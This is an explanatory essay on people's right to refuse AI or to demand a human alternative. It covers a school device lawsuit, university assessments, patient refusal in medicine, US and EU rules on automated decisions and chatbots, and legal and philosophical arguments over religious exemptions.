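On 26 August 2026, seven families sued the Lower Merion School District near Philadelphia, which has about 8,600 pupils, for refusing to let their children opt out of school computers. *These Parents Want to Opt Their Kids Out of Ed Tech* (Walsh, 2026) explains that they claim a Fourteenth Amendment right to direct their children's upbringing, which the Supreme Court has recognised since the 1920s, and do not rely on religion. They say their case is "not about curriculum" and challenges only the way the district teaches.

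The complaint is about iPads and laptops in general, and AI is a small part of it. The families say their children come across pornography and violent games on school devices, and that readily available chatbots can "impede learning" and "encourage cheating", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Lower Merion's technology policy is an unconstitutional 'digital free-for-all'*. Most of their reasons are not conscientious objections in the strict sense, because a district that fixed these problems might satisfy some of the families. The case still matters to conscientious objectors because the right the families claim does not depend on their reasons. If they win, a humanist parent could refuse an AI tutor on the same basis as a religious one.

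Yair Lev, the lead plaintiff, used Lower Merion's former opt-out policy to take his son off the kindergarten iPad. He said in a court declaration that the boy did hard mathematics problems by hand instead and called this his favourite part of the day. That is a plaintiff's account of one child, but it suggests that at least one teacher found an alternative without much trouble. The families allege that the superintendent, Frank Ranelli, told principals to refuse such requests while the policy was still in force. The school board repealed the policy in June, and one member said it had never been meant as a broad right to refuse devices.

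The district denies the allegations. In August the board adopted a new policy that reduces the use of devices for everyone. Children up to second grade no longer have their own devices, and third- and fourth-graders use them only under a teacher's direction. Fifth- and sixth-graders' devices stay in the classroom unless parents want them at home, and seventh- and eighth-graders face no penalty for skipping computer-based homework. High-school students carry a device all day. The policy arguably addresses many of the parents' concerns, but it doesn't let any family opt out. Three of the seven families had already withdrawn their children from the district, and another had decided not to enrol.

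Two lawyers interviewed by Walsh doubt that the families will win. Rena Lindevaldsen, a law professor at Liberty University, would like them to win but thinks their claim goes a step or two beyond what the Supreme Court has recognised. David Rubin, whose firm represents 115 New Jersey school districts, does not give it "very high odds". He expects judges to uphold the policy if it rationally serves a legitimate purpose, and to leave disputes over educational technology to elected boards. Andrew Liddell, a lawyer for the families, says the district must show a compelling interest because the families are asserting a fundamental right. The choice of standard will probably settle the case, since school policies usually pass the first test and fail the second.

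The families' best recent authority is *Mirabelli v. Bonta* (March 2026), where the Supreme Court sided with California parents who wanted schools to tell them if their children changed gender identity at school. Some of those parents relied on the Fourteenth Amendment rather than religion. Lindevaldsen notes, however, that the decision rested partly on concern for the children's mental health, which is harder to cite when objecting to school laptops.

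The families have asked for a preliminary injunction to restore the opt-out while the case continues. The judge had not ruled when schools reopened, according to FOX 29's *'Clearly an issue of privacy'*.

### Learning outcome or tool

University students are mostly adults who object for themselves, so a right that belongs to parents is of little use to them. A student at a public university has free-exercise rights of her own, but the government may generally burden religion through a neutral rule that applies to everyone. "All students must complete the AI exercise" looks like such a rule, so whether she can refuse will usually depend on the university.

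In *When students conscientiously object to using AI* (Times Higher Education, 2026), Guy Curtis of the University of Western Australia suggests that educators should ask a question before making AI compulsory in an assessment. They should ask whether using AI is a learning outcome, meaning something the course promises its graduates can do, or merely a tool.

A history module might require students to use a chatbot to find and summarise sources before they write an essay on the causes of a war. The module is meant to teach them to weigh evidence, and the chatbot only saves time. A student who objects can search the library catalogue and write her own summaries. The examiner can mark her essay by the same criteria as everyone else's, so excusing her does not lower the standard of the degree. She will probably need more time, and the university would have to decide whether to extend her deadline.

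A radiography module might test whether students can catch the mistakes an AI system makes when it reads scans, a skill that hospitals using such systems need in their staff. A student who refuses to look at the AI's readings has not shown that she has this skill, and passing her anyway would mislead her future employers and perhaps endanger patients. The university can fairly refuse to excuse her, but it should first find out what she objects to. If she is unwilling only to operate the system herself, a lecturer could give her readings that someone else has generated, and she could still show that she can find the errors. Kentucky made the same distinction for Durman.

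A weakness of the test is that departments write their own learning outcomes. A history department could add "students will use generative AI effectively" to its module description, and using the tool would become an outcome. Alito's complaint about Montgomery County applies here, because the institution would have created the difficulty it cited against the objector. A university could guard against this by asking whether a graduate who lacked the skill would be worse at the subject. The answer is clear for the radiographer but debatable for the historian. It may change as professions adopt AI, as it may for workers.

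Many students who avoid AI do so for reasons that an exemption for conscience would not cover. The University of British Columbia's *Student Use of AI* describes a 2026 survey at the university in which students who held back from using AI cited concerns about its accuracy and academic integrity as well as its wider harms.

The test also doesn't help a student who objects to having a machine mark her work, since being marked by AI is neither something she learns nor a tool she uses. *Students are lobbying for a university-wide ethical AI stance* (Deakin, 2026) describes a motion that campaigners at the University of Warwick proposed in October 2026. It would commit the students' union to lobbying the university to confirm that students can complete every module without AI, and to ensure that AI never grades their assessments. A university that agreed would not need to examine anyone's reasons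 for objecting, because every student could study without AI.

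## Offering everyone a human alternative without asking why

People in the second camp want to extend what the Warwick campaigners want for students to everyone who deals with an institution. The institution would keep a human alternative, a way to get the same service or decision from a person, and offer it to anyone who asks.

One reason not to ask is that having to prove a belief can be humiliating or risky. David Durman had a lawyer's help when he discussed his sincerity with university officials. A woman claiming housing benefit would have to explain her religion to the office that decides whether she can pay her rent, and she might reasonably prefer to put up with the chatbot. If nobody asks, the office also never has to decide whether her concern for the earth is religious or political.

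The case for a human alternative is much stronger in government services than in shops. A shopper who objects to one retailer's chatbot can usually buy elsewhere, but taxpayers cannot switch to another tax authority. *Artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy, and the rule of law* (2021), a primer, lists a right to refuse interaction with AI that could harm human dignity, and a right to a human being's help, particularly in public services. A related proposal, *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework for AI* (2022), tells developers to reconsider a project if people cannot switch to a human when they feel their dignity is at risk, so the person's own feeling is enough to justify the switch.

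A human alternative helps people who would otherwise get a service or a decision from AI. It does little for a marketing writer whose manager tells her to use a chatbot. She is the person who would do the work without the chatbot, so she still needs an exemption from using it.

### Refusing AI in medicine

The philosophers Thomas Ploug of Aalborg University and Søren Holm of the University of Manchester have worked out what such a right would involve in hospitals. In 2019 they argued that patients should be able to refuse to let AI diagnose them or plan their treatment. Hatherley (2023) explains in *Data over dialogue*, a doctoral thesis on AI in medicine, that the right has a weak and a strong form. The weak form lets a patient refuse a diagnosis or treatment plan that AI produces entirely by itself, while the strong form lets her refuse any involvement of AI.

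Suppose a dermatologist runs a photograph of a patient's mole through software that estimates the chance of cancer. Under the weak form, the patient can insist that the dermatologist examine the result critically and discuss the options with her. Under the strong form, she can insist that he examine the mole without the software.

Ploug and Holm gave three arguments. The first was that AI would struggle to learn what a patient values. One patient may want to live as long as possible and another to stay out of hospital, and Ploug and Holm thought AI could not hold the open-ended conversation needed to find this out. They also doubted that it could infer a patient's values from her medical records, which rarely mention them, or from social media, where people manage the impression they give. This argument has weakened since 2019, because chatbots can now ask a patient what matters to her and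 discuss her answer at length.

They also argue that AI may be biased against some patients in ways doctors struggle to detect, so patients should choose whether to take that risk. Doctors have biases too, but Ploug and Holm think training, teamwork and the fear of losing their reputation help restrain those biases.

Both arguments support only the weak form. If a doctor asks the patient what she wants and scrutinises the software's output, he has addressed both worries, and the patient has no further reason on these grounds to make him switch it off.

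The strong form rests on the third argument, which concerns what Ploug and Holm call "rational concern" about society. Hatherley (2025) quotes their definition in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*. A concern is rational if the patient can explain consistently how society might end up in an undesirable state, and if her explanation fits the scientific evidence and "the reasonable judgement of a group of informed people". She might fear that doctors will lose their skills, or that a few AI systems will monopolise diagnosis. A dermatologist cannot reassure her by checking the software's answer carefully, because he is still relying on the software and the hospital is still paying for it. She can withhold her own contribution only by refusing any involvement of AI, so this argument can support the strong form when the others cannot. It resembles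 the complicity argument of people who refuse AI because of its energy use.

Ploug and Holm offer five reasons for honouring such concerns:

- A democracy should be sensitive to the rational concerns of groups of citizens and let them act on them.
- Acting on such a concern is an exercise of personal autonomy, which liberal societies promote.
- Health services already accommodate minority convictions, such as those of Jehovah's Witnesses.
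- Refusals might reduce the harms that patients fear.
- Rational concerns respond to evidence, which gives society an ethical and epistemic reason to let patients act on them.

The fourth reason is weak for any individual patient, because one refusal will hardly affect how many dermatologists keep their skills. The third reason supports a broader right than the one Ploug and Holm defend. Hospitals let Jehovah's Witnesses refuse blood without asking whether a group of informed people would find their reasons persuasive, and a test of rational concern would probably exclude them. A follower of the Gur rule would fail the test too, and hospital staff would again have to judge patients' beliefs. The second camp would do better to drop the test and rely on autonomy, which covers patients whatever their reasons.

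### How far the strong form can go

In his thesis, Hatherley accepted the right to refuse and used it to argue that doctors must tell patients when they use AI, since patients can't refuse something they don't know about. By 2025 he had rejected the strong form of the right. He objects that patients have long had rational concerns about managed care, in which insurers control costs by limiting which doctors and treatments they cover, yet have no right to refuse it. He also expects manufacturers to build AI into X-ray, MRI and ECG machines, so a hospital honouring the strong form would have to maintain a second set of equipment without AI.

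Managed care shows that a reasonable worry about an institution does not by itself entitle anyone to a separate one. Ploug and Holm anticipated the problem with equipment and suggested that a patient could ask for less AI if she cannot avoid it altogether. Hatherley thinks this severely weakens their rationale. That seems too harsh for patients worried about AI's effects on society, since using less AI also contributes less to the harms they fear. But the compromise fails for a patient whose religion forbids any use of AI.

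*Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care* supports refusal most firmly where a language model threatens privacy, fair treatment or meaningful human oversight, and less firmly where accommodating it would require a hospital to maintain parallel staff or systems. Many respondents to a pilot survey, *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)*, thought patients should be able to reject AI even when doing so was unwise. But several wondered whether patients would still have a meaningful choice in future. One asked what would happen if AI routinely read scans and people lost the skill, and another said that without an equally available alternative "it's not really a right that can be enacted".

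British law does not clearly give people even a limited right to a human alternative without giving a reason. According to *Ethical and legal considerations influencing human involvement*, patients can refuse treatment for any reason, including distrust of AI, but it is unclear whether they can stop a laboratory from using AI to analyse slides of their tissue.

Ploug and Holm have since defended other rights. In *The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis* (2022), they argue that the second opinion need not come from a physician. An opinion from another machine could help a patient who fears a mistake, but it would be useless to one who objects to machines. Holm has also kept the original demand, listing a right to "human only" care in his 2024 lecture slides, *AI threat to autonomy*.

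### The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights

In its 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, President Biden's White House proposed that members of the public should be able to opt out of automated systems in favour of a person "where appropriate". The principle, called *Human Alternatives, Consideration, and Fallback*, applies to companies as well as government, wherever a system affects people's rights, opportunities or access to services. Under the principle, the opt-out should be easy to find, and people who use it should not be worse off.

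The White House gave mainly practical reasons why people avoid automated systems. The systems may be faulty, biased or inconvenient, or may replace a paper process that people were used to. It also cited an unemployment benefits system in Colorado that required applicants to verify their identity with a smartphone and offered no readily available human option, so many people could not get benefits. But nobody would have to give a reason for choosing a human, so the principle would protect conscientious objectors as well as people who don't own a smartphone.

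The main limit is the phrase "where appropriate". The White House based it on what people can reasonably expect in a given context, and those expectations may fall as institutions lay off staff. A caller in 2022 expected a person to answer the phone at a benefits office. If her children never reach a person there, they may have no reasonable expectation of one. The first camp has a similar difficulty with undue hardship.

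The Blueprint was never binding, as American Banker's *What the White House's blueprint for an AI bill of rights means for banks* noted at the time.

### Federal agencies before and after April 2025

For a few months, federal agencies had a binding duty to let people "conveniently opt-out from the AI functionality in favor of a human alternative". The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which issues instructions to agencies on the president's behalf, created this duty in March 2024 with memorandum M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*.

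The duty covered "rights-impacting" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal or similarly significant effect on someone's rights, opportunities or access to critical services. This would clearly include a system that recommends whether to approve a benefit claim, but probably not an AI helpline that only answers general questions, so even this rule might not have helped someone who objects to talking to AI.

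Agencies had to offer the opt-out only "where practicable". They did not have to offer it for AI used solely against fraud or cyberattacks, or in criminal investigations. An agency's chief AI officer could also waive the duty if the human alternative would be less fair, for instance because caseworkers treated some groups worse than the software did. The officer could do the same if an opt-out would impose "undue hardship" on the agency. An employer who relies on undue hardship may have to prove it in court, whereas here the agency's own official decided.

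The duty applied from 1 December 2024. On 3 April 2025 OMB, now under President Trump, rescinded the memorandum and replaced it with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. The law firm Covington, in *OMB Issues First Trump 2.0 Era Requirements* (2025), lists the opt-out among the duties that the new memorandum leaves out.

Under M-25-21, people affected by an AI-enabled decision should have access to "a timely human review" and a chance to appeal against negative effects, "when appropriate". An agency's chief AI officer can waive this requirement for a particular system after finding in writing that the requirement would increase risks overall or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The memorandum remains the basis of federal practice. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) uses the memorandum's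 definition of "high-impact" AI, which is broadly similar to the old category.

An appeal is a poor substitute for an opt-out if the claimant thinks a machine should not judge her at all. By the time she can appeal, the machine has already judged her, and if the agency approves her claim she has nothing to appeal. M-25-21 mentions opting out only for pilot projects, where agencies should let people choose whether to take part "when possible". A claimant might therefore be able to refuse a system during the pilot but lose that choice when the agency adopts it permanently.

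### Article 22 in Europe

The European Union has had a more durable rule since 2018. Article 22 of its General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. This right closely resembles Ploug and Holm's weak form. It applies to public bodies as well as companies, but not to a chatbot that only answers questions or to a decision by a caseworker who has genuinely considered an AI recommendation.

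Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts fully automated decisions, has three exceptions. An institution may automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if she has explicitly consented, or if EU or national law authorises it and protects her interests. In the first two cases she can still ask for a human to intervene. The third exception matters most in dealings with the state, because a parliament can pass a law that lets the state's own agencies automate their decisions.

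In *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right* (2024), Hannah van Kolfschooten of the University of Amsterdam examined whether patients could use Article 22 of the GDPR to refuse automated medical decisions. According to the abstract, the EU's newer AI Act contains no such right, and scholars have severely criticised Article 22 for having little practical effect. She proposes an interpretation of the article that would strengthen patients' rights.

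### Reaching a person at a public agency in 2026

Article 22 and the American memoranda concern decisions, but many people just want a person to answer the telephone. The United States has surprisingly little law on this for public agencies.

M-25-21 gives nobody a general right to deal with a person from the start. California goes further for its state agencies. Under *Government Code section 11549.66*, an agency that uses generative AI to communicate directly with someone about services or benefits must disclose this, prominently in writing or aloud in a call. It must also tell the person how to contact a human employee, according to the summary of existing law in BillSponsor's *California Assembly Bill 2412* (2026). The rule doesn't require the agency to make sure an employee is available. The bill, which would amend the rule, passed the state Assembly in May.

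*An Act to amend the state technology law*, a bill introduced in the New York State Assembly on 1 April 2026, would stop state agency hotlines from relying exclusively on automated answering systems. This suggests that no New York law had clearly prohibited the practice.

Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed the Right to Human Customer Service Act (AB 1609) on 28 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. If a customer asks for a person, the company must try to provide one within 15 minutes or call the customer back (PYMNTS, *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs*, 2026). The callback must come within one business day, and the law covers private businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue that offer customer service chatbots (Faisal, *California Gives Customers the Right to a Human Agent*, 2026). Breaches can cost up to $10,000 (GovBuddy,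 *AB 1609*, 2026). Exemptions include some hospital communications and consumer reporting agencies (CalMatters, *AB 1609*).

Customers do not have to give a reason, so the law comes close to what the second camp wants. But people who are forbidden to talk to AI at all, such as followers of the Gur rule, could not even ask a chatbot for a human. According to GovBuddy's summary, companies must also post contact information on their websites, which would help them if it leads directly to a person.

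The EU has taken a similar step for shoppers. Wilson's *EU gives consumers right to talk to human instead of AI chatbot* (2026) reported in July that new EU rules would soon let them ask for human help. The Connaught Telegraph's *New law gives consumers right to speak to human instead of chatbot* (2026) describes the right as applying to shopping by telephone.

These laws reverse the second camp's priorities. Californians with a complaint about a large retailer will have a deadline to rely on, but those asking a state agency about their benefits will have only a notice telling them whom to contact. Legislators may have acted on companies first because chatbots had already annoyed so many of their customers. Making companies pay for staff is also cheaper for a legislature than paying for them from its own budget. Neither explanation means that people with no other provider have a weaker claim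 to reach a person.

### When the person only approves the machine's answer

A right to a human does little good if the human just agrees with the machine. Suppose a benefits claimant opts out and gets a caseworker. She has four minutes before the next case and sees that the software recommends refusal, so she will probably refuse the claim. M-24-10 called this tendency to favour a machine's suggestions, and to overlook evidence against them, "automation bias". According to the *Response to Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada Consultation Proposals* (2020), participants in a consultation on Canadian privacy law feared that people who rely absolutely on automated decisions eventually lose the habit of criticising them.

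Staff may also be afraid to disagree with a system. The White House described a patient who could not get pain medication because hospital software had confused her medication history with her dog's. Even after she found the error, her doctors were afraid to override the software.

This objection is most serious for the weak form of the right, because an institution could comply by having an employee sign the software's decisions. The EU's Court of Justice partly addressed this problem in the *SCHUFA* case of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated how likely people were to repay loans, and argued that any decision belonged to the lender who received the score. The Court held that producing the score was an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. The Court was ruling on credit scores, but by the same reasoning, Article 22 should still apply to a decision signed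 by a caseworker who nearly always follows the software.

Rules can also state what the human must be able to do. *Preventive governance for patient-centred medical AI* argues that a clinician must have the information and opportunity to understand the AI's decision, intervene, and change or reverse its effects, not just be present. The White House also wanted staff to be trained against automation bias, and it wanted agencies to make sure that a human's decision to overrule the system takes effect everywhere, including in the automated records, as the patient with the dog's prescriptions needed.

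The timing of human involvement matters even more. A reviewer on appeal usually starts from a decision the machine has already made. Under an opt-out, a caseworker can start from the claimant's own documents and decide before seeing any recommendation. Agencies could also check whether reviewers are thinking for themselves by hiding the recommendation in a sample of cases and comparing those decisions with the ones reviewers make when they can see it. The share of AI decisions that reviewers overturn is a less clear measure, because a low figure could mean either that the software is accurate or that reviewers aren't checking it.

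Hatherley also argues that if an AI system is unreliable, the hospital should restrict it or stop using it, and that asking patients to accept the risk lets the hospital avoid blame. Likewise, if a benefits office's software wrongly refused someone, the office could tell her she should have opted out. The second camp can accept this point and still defend the right, because an agency can owe everyone both a system that works and a way around it.

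A caseworker who decides independently would satisfy an objector who wants a person to be responsible for the decision, but not one who wants no AI used on his case at all. The agency may still use AI to sort the post or schedule appointments, and whether he can object to the state's internal use of technology is a separate dispute. Offering such caseworkers to everyone also costs money, and the amount depends on how many people ask for one.

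## Applying one rule to everyone

People in the third camp want an institution to decide whether it has good reason to require AI, and then apply that decision to everyone. The political philosopher Brian Barry made the best-known case for this approach in *Culture and Equality* (2001). He was writing about Sikhs who ask to ride motorcycles without helmets and about religious methods of slaughter, but his argument is easy to apply to AI.

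Barry wrote that the case for a law is usually "strong enough to rule out exemptions", and that if it is not, there should probably be no law at all (quoted in Zala 2010, *Standing as Equals*, a master's thesis on exemptions). Patten (2016), in *Religious Exemptions and Fairness*, illustrates the argument with Barry's example of animal slaughter. Barry thought a state could sensibly let people balance animal suffering against their wish to eat meat, or could ban the most cruel methods. He saw no sense in banning those methods and then permitting them for religious reasons.

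Suppose a manager tells a team of copywriters to draft with a chatbot, then lets one of them write by hand because her religion forbids it. If the business carries on as before, a colleague who simply prefers to write alone can fairly ask why he still has to use the chatbot. The manager may have a good reason, such as clients paying for a volume of copy that nobody can produce by hand, but that reason would apply to the religious writer too. Without a good reason, the manager should drop the requirement for the whole team. Either way, neither writer has to explain their beliefs. Barry's argument therefore counts against badly justified AI mandates as much as against exemptions for objectors.

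Barry also denied that a rule is unfair just because it burdens some people more than others. Speed limits restrict only those who like to drive fast, and laws against drunk driving make no difference to people who do not drink. He accepted that an unequal burden can be a sign of unfairness, but thought anyone who complains of such a burden must show exactly what is unfair about it.

This position overlaps with the second camp's, because "any applicant may ask for a person" is also one rule for everyone. The two camps disagree when the institution has good reason not to offer a person to everyone. The second camp would still press for the human alternative, while the third would require every applicant, including the devout, to use the AI.

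### Skill, harm and theology

Some jobs consist largely of using AI. If an insurer hires someone to supervise the AI agents that process its claims and she refuses to deal with them, an exemption would leave her with nothing to do.

The argument about skill is weaker where the employer wants a result and AI is only one way to get it. The employer could then set everyone the same standard, such as twenty accurate product descriptions a week, without naming a tool. An objector could meet the target by hand, perhaps by working longer, and if she missed it, the employer would treat her like anyone else who missed it. This may be the most attractive version of the third camp's position, because the employer never has to consider anyone's conscience. The rule becomes harsh if the employer keeps raising the target to match what AI can do.

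Refusing AI may also harm the person who refuses. If an AI agent can settle a benefit application in an hour and a caseworker needs six weeks, an applicant who insists on the caseworker may be unable to pay her rent. But liberal societies generally let adults make choices that may harm them for the sake of their beliefs. Hospitals, for example, let Jehovah's Witnesses refuse blood. Patten accepts that the state may sometimes restrict people for their own good, but he thinks it needs an especially weighty reason where religion is involved. The risk of delay probably doesn't justify making the applicant use the AI agent, though it is a good reason to warn her.

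The argument is much stronger when a parent refuses for a child. If software finds fractures that doctors miss, a father who refuses to let it check his daughter's X-ray is risking her health for his convictions. In *Prince v. Massachusetts* (1944), the Supreme Court upheld the use of a child labour law against a Jehovah's Witness whose young ward had offered religious magazines in the street. A hospital or school relying on this argument would need evidence that its own system does better for children than the people it replaces.

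The third camp also argues that officials should not rule on theology. An agency that excuses a follower of the Gur rule, but not a Catholic who refuses AI after reading *Magnifica Humanitas*, seems to be ranking their beliefs. In a separate opinion in *United States v. Lee* (1982), Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that the main reason for a strong presumption against religious exemptions from taxes was the need to keep government "out of the business of evaluating the relative merits of differing religious claims".

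American law already reduces this danger, because courts do not decide whether a belief is correct. In *Lee*, the government argued that paying a tax would not threaten the integrity of the Amish faith, but the Court accepted the Amish man's own account. Officials must still judge whether a belief is sincere and religious, though the second camp's approach would spare them that too. The argument about theology therefore favours asking nobody for reasons, and an institution can do that without requiring everyone to use AI.

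### An AI interview under *Lee* and *Smith*

The Amish man in *Lee* was a farmer and carpenter who employed other Amish during the 1970s. The Amish believe they have a religious duty to provide for their own elderly and needy, so he did not pay social security taxes for his workers. The Internal Revenue Service assessed him for more than $27,000. He paid $91 and sued for a refund.

All nine justices ruled against him. Chief Justice Warren Burger agreed that the tax conflicted with the man's religion, but held that the government may limit religious liberty when doing so is "essential to accomplish an overriding governmental interest". Social security depended on compulsory contributions, and Burger saw no principled way to separate them from other taxes. If the Amish could refuse to pay, pacifists could withhold the share of their income tax that pays for war.

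Suppose a state agency has an AI agent interview every applicant for unemployment benefits by telephone. A woman who follows the Gur rule asks for a caseworker, and the agency refuses and closes her application. She would have a reasonable chance under the test in *Lee*. A caseworker could ask her the same questions, and the benefits programme does not depend on everyone speaking to the AI agent as social security depended on everyone paying. Burger also remarked that people who choose to go into business cannot impose the limits of their faith on the laws that govern it, but that applies less to her, because she lost her job and needs the money.

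The agency's best reply would be that it cannot sort through large numbers of similar requests. Stevens thought the Court had ruled against the Amish man for this reason alone, since exempting him would probably have saved the system money. He also pointed out that religious tax exemptions would give every citizen a financial motive to join the favoured sects. Refusing an AI interview brings no tax benefit, but some applicants might claim a religious objection if they thought a caseworker would be more sympathetic.

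Stevens wanted a rule requiring objectors to show a unique reason for an exemption. Eight years later the Court came close to adopting one in *Employment Division, Department of Human Resources of Oregon v. Smith* (1990). Oregon had refused unemployment benefits to people who lost their jobs for taking peyote, a cactus containing the hallucinogen mescaline, in religious ceremonies. Justice Antonin Scalia held that the state could apply its general ban on the drug to them. The National Constitution Center's *Employment Division v. Smith* opens with his statement that the Court had never treated religious belief as an excuse for disobeying a valid law.

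*Legal Advocacy*, a briefing from the National Association of Counties (NACo), explains that under the resulting test, a law that does not single out religion and allows no case-by-case secular exceptions only has to pass "rational basis" review, the most lenient kind, even if it burdens someone's faith. The woman who refuses the AI interview would almost certainly lose under this test if the agency made no exceptions at all. The agency would only have to show that the interviews serve a legitimate purpose, such as saving staff time, even though one interview with a caseworker costs very little.

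Scalia conceded that religious minorities would sometimes fail to win exemptions through politics. In a passage quoted by the Pew Research Center, he preferred this to "a system in which each conscience is a law unto itself". He objected partly to judges weighing the social importance of laws against religious beliefs, which the third camp also wants officials to avoid.

### Where Congress and later cases cut *Smith* back

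Congress responded with the Religious Freedom Restoration Act of 1993. Under the Act, the government may substantially burden someone's religion only if applying the burden "to the person" furthers a compelling interest and is the least restrictive way to do so. Teaching American History's *Employment Division, Department of Human Resources of Oregon v. Smith* notes that the Supreme Court overturned one version of the Act in *City of Boerne v. Flores* (1997). Since that decision, the Act has bound the federal government but not the states, many of which have passed similar laws.

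The Gur follower's prospects would therefore depend on which agency interviewed her. If she applied for a federal disability benefit, the agency would have to explain why *she* must speak to the AI, and a general saving across millions of applicants would not be enough. That would be very hard for an agency that still employed caseworkers. If she applied to a state agency in a state without such a law, she would have to rely on the Constitution, and so on *Smith*. *Smith* does not, however, relieve employers covered by Title VII of the duty to show undue hardship.

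*Fulton v. City of Philadelphia* (2021) made *Smith* easier to avoid. Philadelphia had stopped referring foster children to a Catholic agency that would not certify same-sex couples as foster parents. The city's standard contract prohibited agencies from rejecting couples on that ground, but it let a commissioner grant exceptions at their sole discretion. The Supreme Court unanimously ruled for the agency. The possibility of exceptions meant that the rule was not generally applicable, even though no commissioner had ever granted one. The city therefore needed a compelling reason to refuse the agency an exception, and the Court found that it had none.

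A benefits office that lets supervisors arrange a human interview "for good cause" would be in much the same position as Philadelphia. It would have to give the Gur follower a caseworker or show a compelling reason not to. The constitutional protection for "one rule for everyone" is therefore strongest where an agency actually has one rule. Few agencies could run telephone interviews that way, because they would at least have to make other arrangements for deaf applicants.

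The Court is considering whether an exception of that kind would help a religious objector. In *St. Mary Catholic Parish v. Roy*, Catholic preschools in Colorado want to join a state-funded programme without following its rule of giving every family an equal opportunity to enrol. Colorado lets other preschools favour some groups, such as low-income families and children with disabilities. According to Law Week Colorado's *Supreme Court will hear Colorado Catholic preschool case*, the appeals court found neither exemptions for comparable secular conduct nor a system of individual, discretionary exemptions. On that reasoning, an agency that excuses deaf applicants from an AI interview would not have to excuse the Gur follower. She could win if the justices decide that a wider range of secular exceptions stops a rule from being generally applicable.

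The Court heard the case on 3 November 2026 and seemed likely to side with the preschools, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court seems likely to side with Catholic preschools in fight*. It will not overrule *Smith* in this case, because it left out the preschools' request to do so when it accepted *St. Mary Catholic Parish v. Roy* (2026). The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Court Has No Interest In Overruling Smith* (2026) describes *Fulton* as the closest the Court will get to overruling *Smith*.

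The argument in November was also about whether the law is workable. The Free Speech Center's *Supreme Court hears challenge to Catholic preschools' exclusion from Colo.-funded program* (2026) reports that Justice Sonia Sotomayor, who had predicted chaos in the storybook case, defended the existing rule as "a clear line". Sarah Harris, arguing for the Trump administration, answered that the Court "currently has a mess". Both have a point, because *Smith* as Scalia wrote it is easy to apply, but an agency cannot yet know which exceptions would make it lose the protection of *Smith*.

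### When a fair rule falls harder on some people

Defenders of exemptions reject Barry's view of unequal burdens. The political theorist Cécile Laborde argues that some commitments, unlike preferences, are impossible to give up without remorse, shame or guilt. Her example is a police force that requires every officer to be clean-shaven and bare-headed. Even if the force does not mean to exclude anyone, the rule places little burden on most recruits but makes a devout Sikh choose between his career and his faith.

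Patten uses this to answer Barry's dilemma. A public interest can outweigh most people's objections to a rule but not a religious objection, in which case both the rule and the exemption make sense. Minnesota required slow vehicles to display a bright reflective triangle, which some Amish rejected as a "worldly display". For most drivers the triangle was only a matter of taste, so even a small gain in safety could justify requiring it, but the same gain might not justify making these Amish violate their religion. The state's supreme court sided with them. Barry complained that this reasoning would let anyone with a sincere belief have any law adjusted to suit them, unless the state had a compelling interest.

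Patten answers that the reasoning applies only where no prior standard of fairness settles the matter. Fair competition for a job is one such standard. If two copywriters apply for a promotion and the one who uses AI wins it by doing better work, the one who refuses to use AI has no complaint, since her convictions do not entitle her to a promotion she did not earn. The AI interview is harder to classify. Patten accepts that a government may offer services in only one or two languages because more would cost too much, and an agency could defend an AI-only interview in the same way. He adds that saving money is a weaker reason when the rule burdens a religious or similarly deep commitment.

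Another reply to Barry is that ordinary rules already take account of how much they burden people. The In Due Course article *Singh, Sikhs, and turban exemptions* points out that construction workers must wear hard hats but not Kevlar vests, which would also prevent injuries but would be too uncomfortable. A Sikh has a much weightier reason than discomfort for refusing a hard hat. Exempting him gives his interests the same consideration as everyone else's, just as an ambulance may exceed a speed limit set with commuters in mind. A reader objected below the article that ambulances speed for the benefit of other people, while a religious exemption benefits only the believer. This weakens the comparison with ambulances but not the argument about hard hats.

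Barry's supporters could agree that burdens matter but say that the institution should weigh them when it writes the rule. If some applicants believe that talking to AI is a sin, the agency has a reason to keep caseworkers for everyone. But an agency that can't afford caseworkers for a million applicants might be able to keep them, at almost no cost, for the few hundred who object on grounds of conscience. Barry's approach would then make those few hundred speak to the AI for no real gain. Defenders of exemptions have the better argument in such cases, provided that the number of objectors stays small.

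### Accommodation without a right

Some opponents of a right to refuse would still let institutions excuse objectors voluntarily. Laycock (2009), in *The Religious Exemption Debate*, distinguishes people who would prohibit all exemptions from people who would allow them only if a legislature enacts them. Barry moved towards a position between requiring exemptions and prohibiting them. Zala reports that Barry thought generosity or social prudence could justify exemptions although justice did not require them, and that in a 2002 reply to a critic he wrote that most of them were merely "not a good idea".

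Legislatures have often taken this course. Before *Lee*, Congress had exempted self-employed Amish from social security taxes, provided they gave up the benefits and their community looked after its dependent members. In Britain, turban-wearing Sikhs have not had to wear hard hats on construction sites since 1989, and *Government overturns turban workplace rule* announced that Parliament had extended the exemption to other workplaces. Papers from the Northern Ireland Assembly show how a legislature can also limit the cost to others. If a Sikh is injured while not wearing a helmet, his employer pays only for the harm he would have suffered with one.

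Erin Maus's employer showed similar generosity, since nobody had established that the law required it to excuse her. An agency could do the same for the Gur follower by offering her a caseworker while denying that she has any right to one. This arrangement is weak because she depends on goodwill. A lone applicant with an unusual belief has nobody to speak for her, whereas the Amish and the Sikhs had recognised communities. The agency could also withdraw the caseworker when its budget shrinks. *Cultural exemptions, equality and basic interests* (2010) rejects the view that prudence is the only ground for exemptions, and defends them by appealing to people's basic interests and the self-respect that democratic citizens need.

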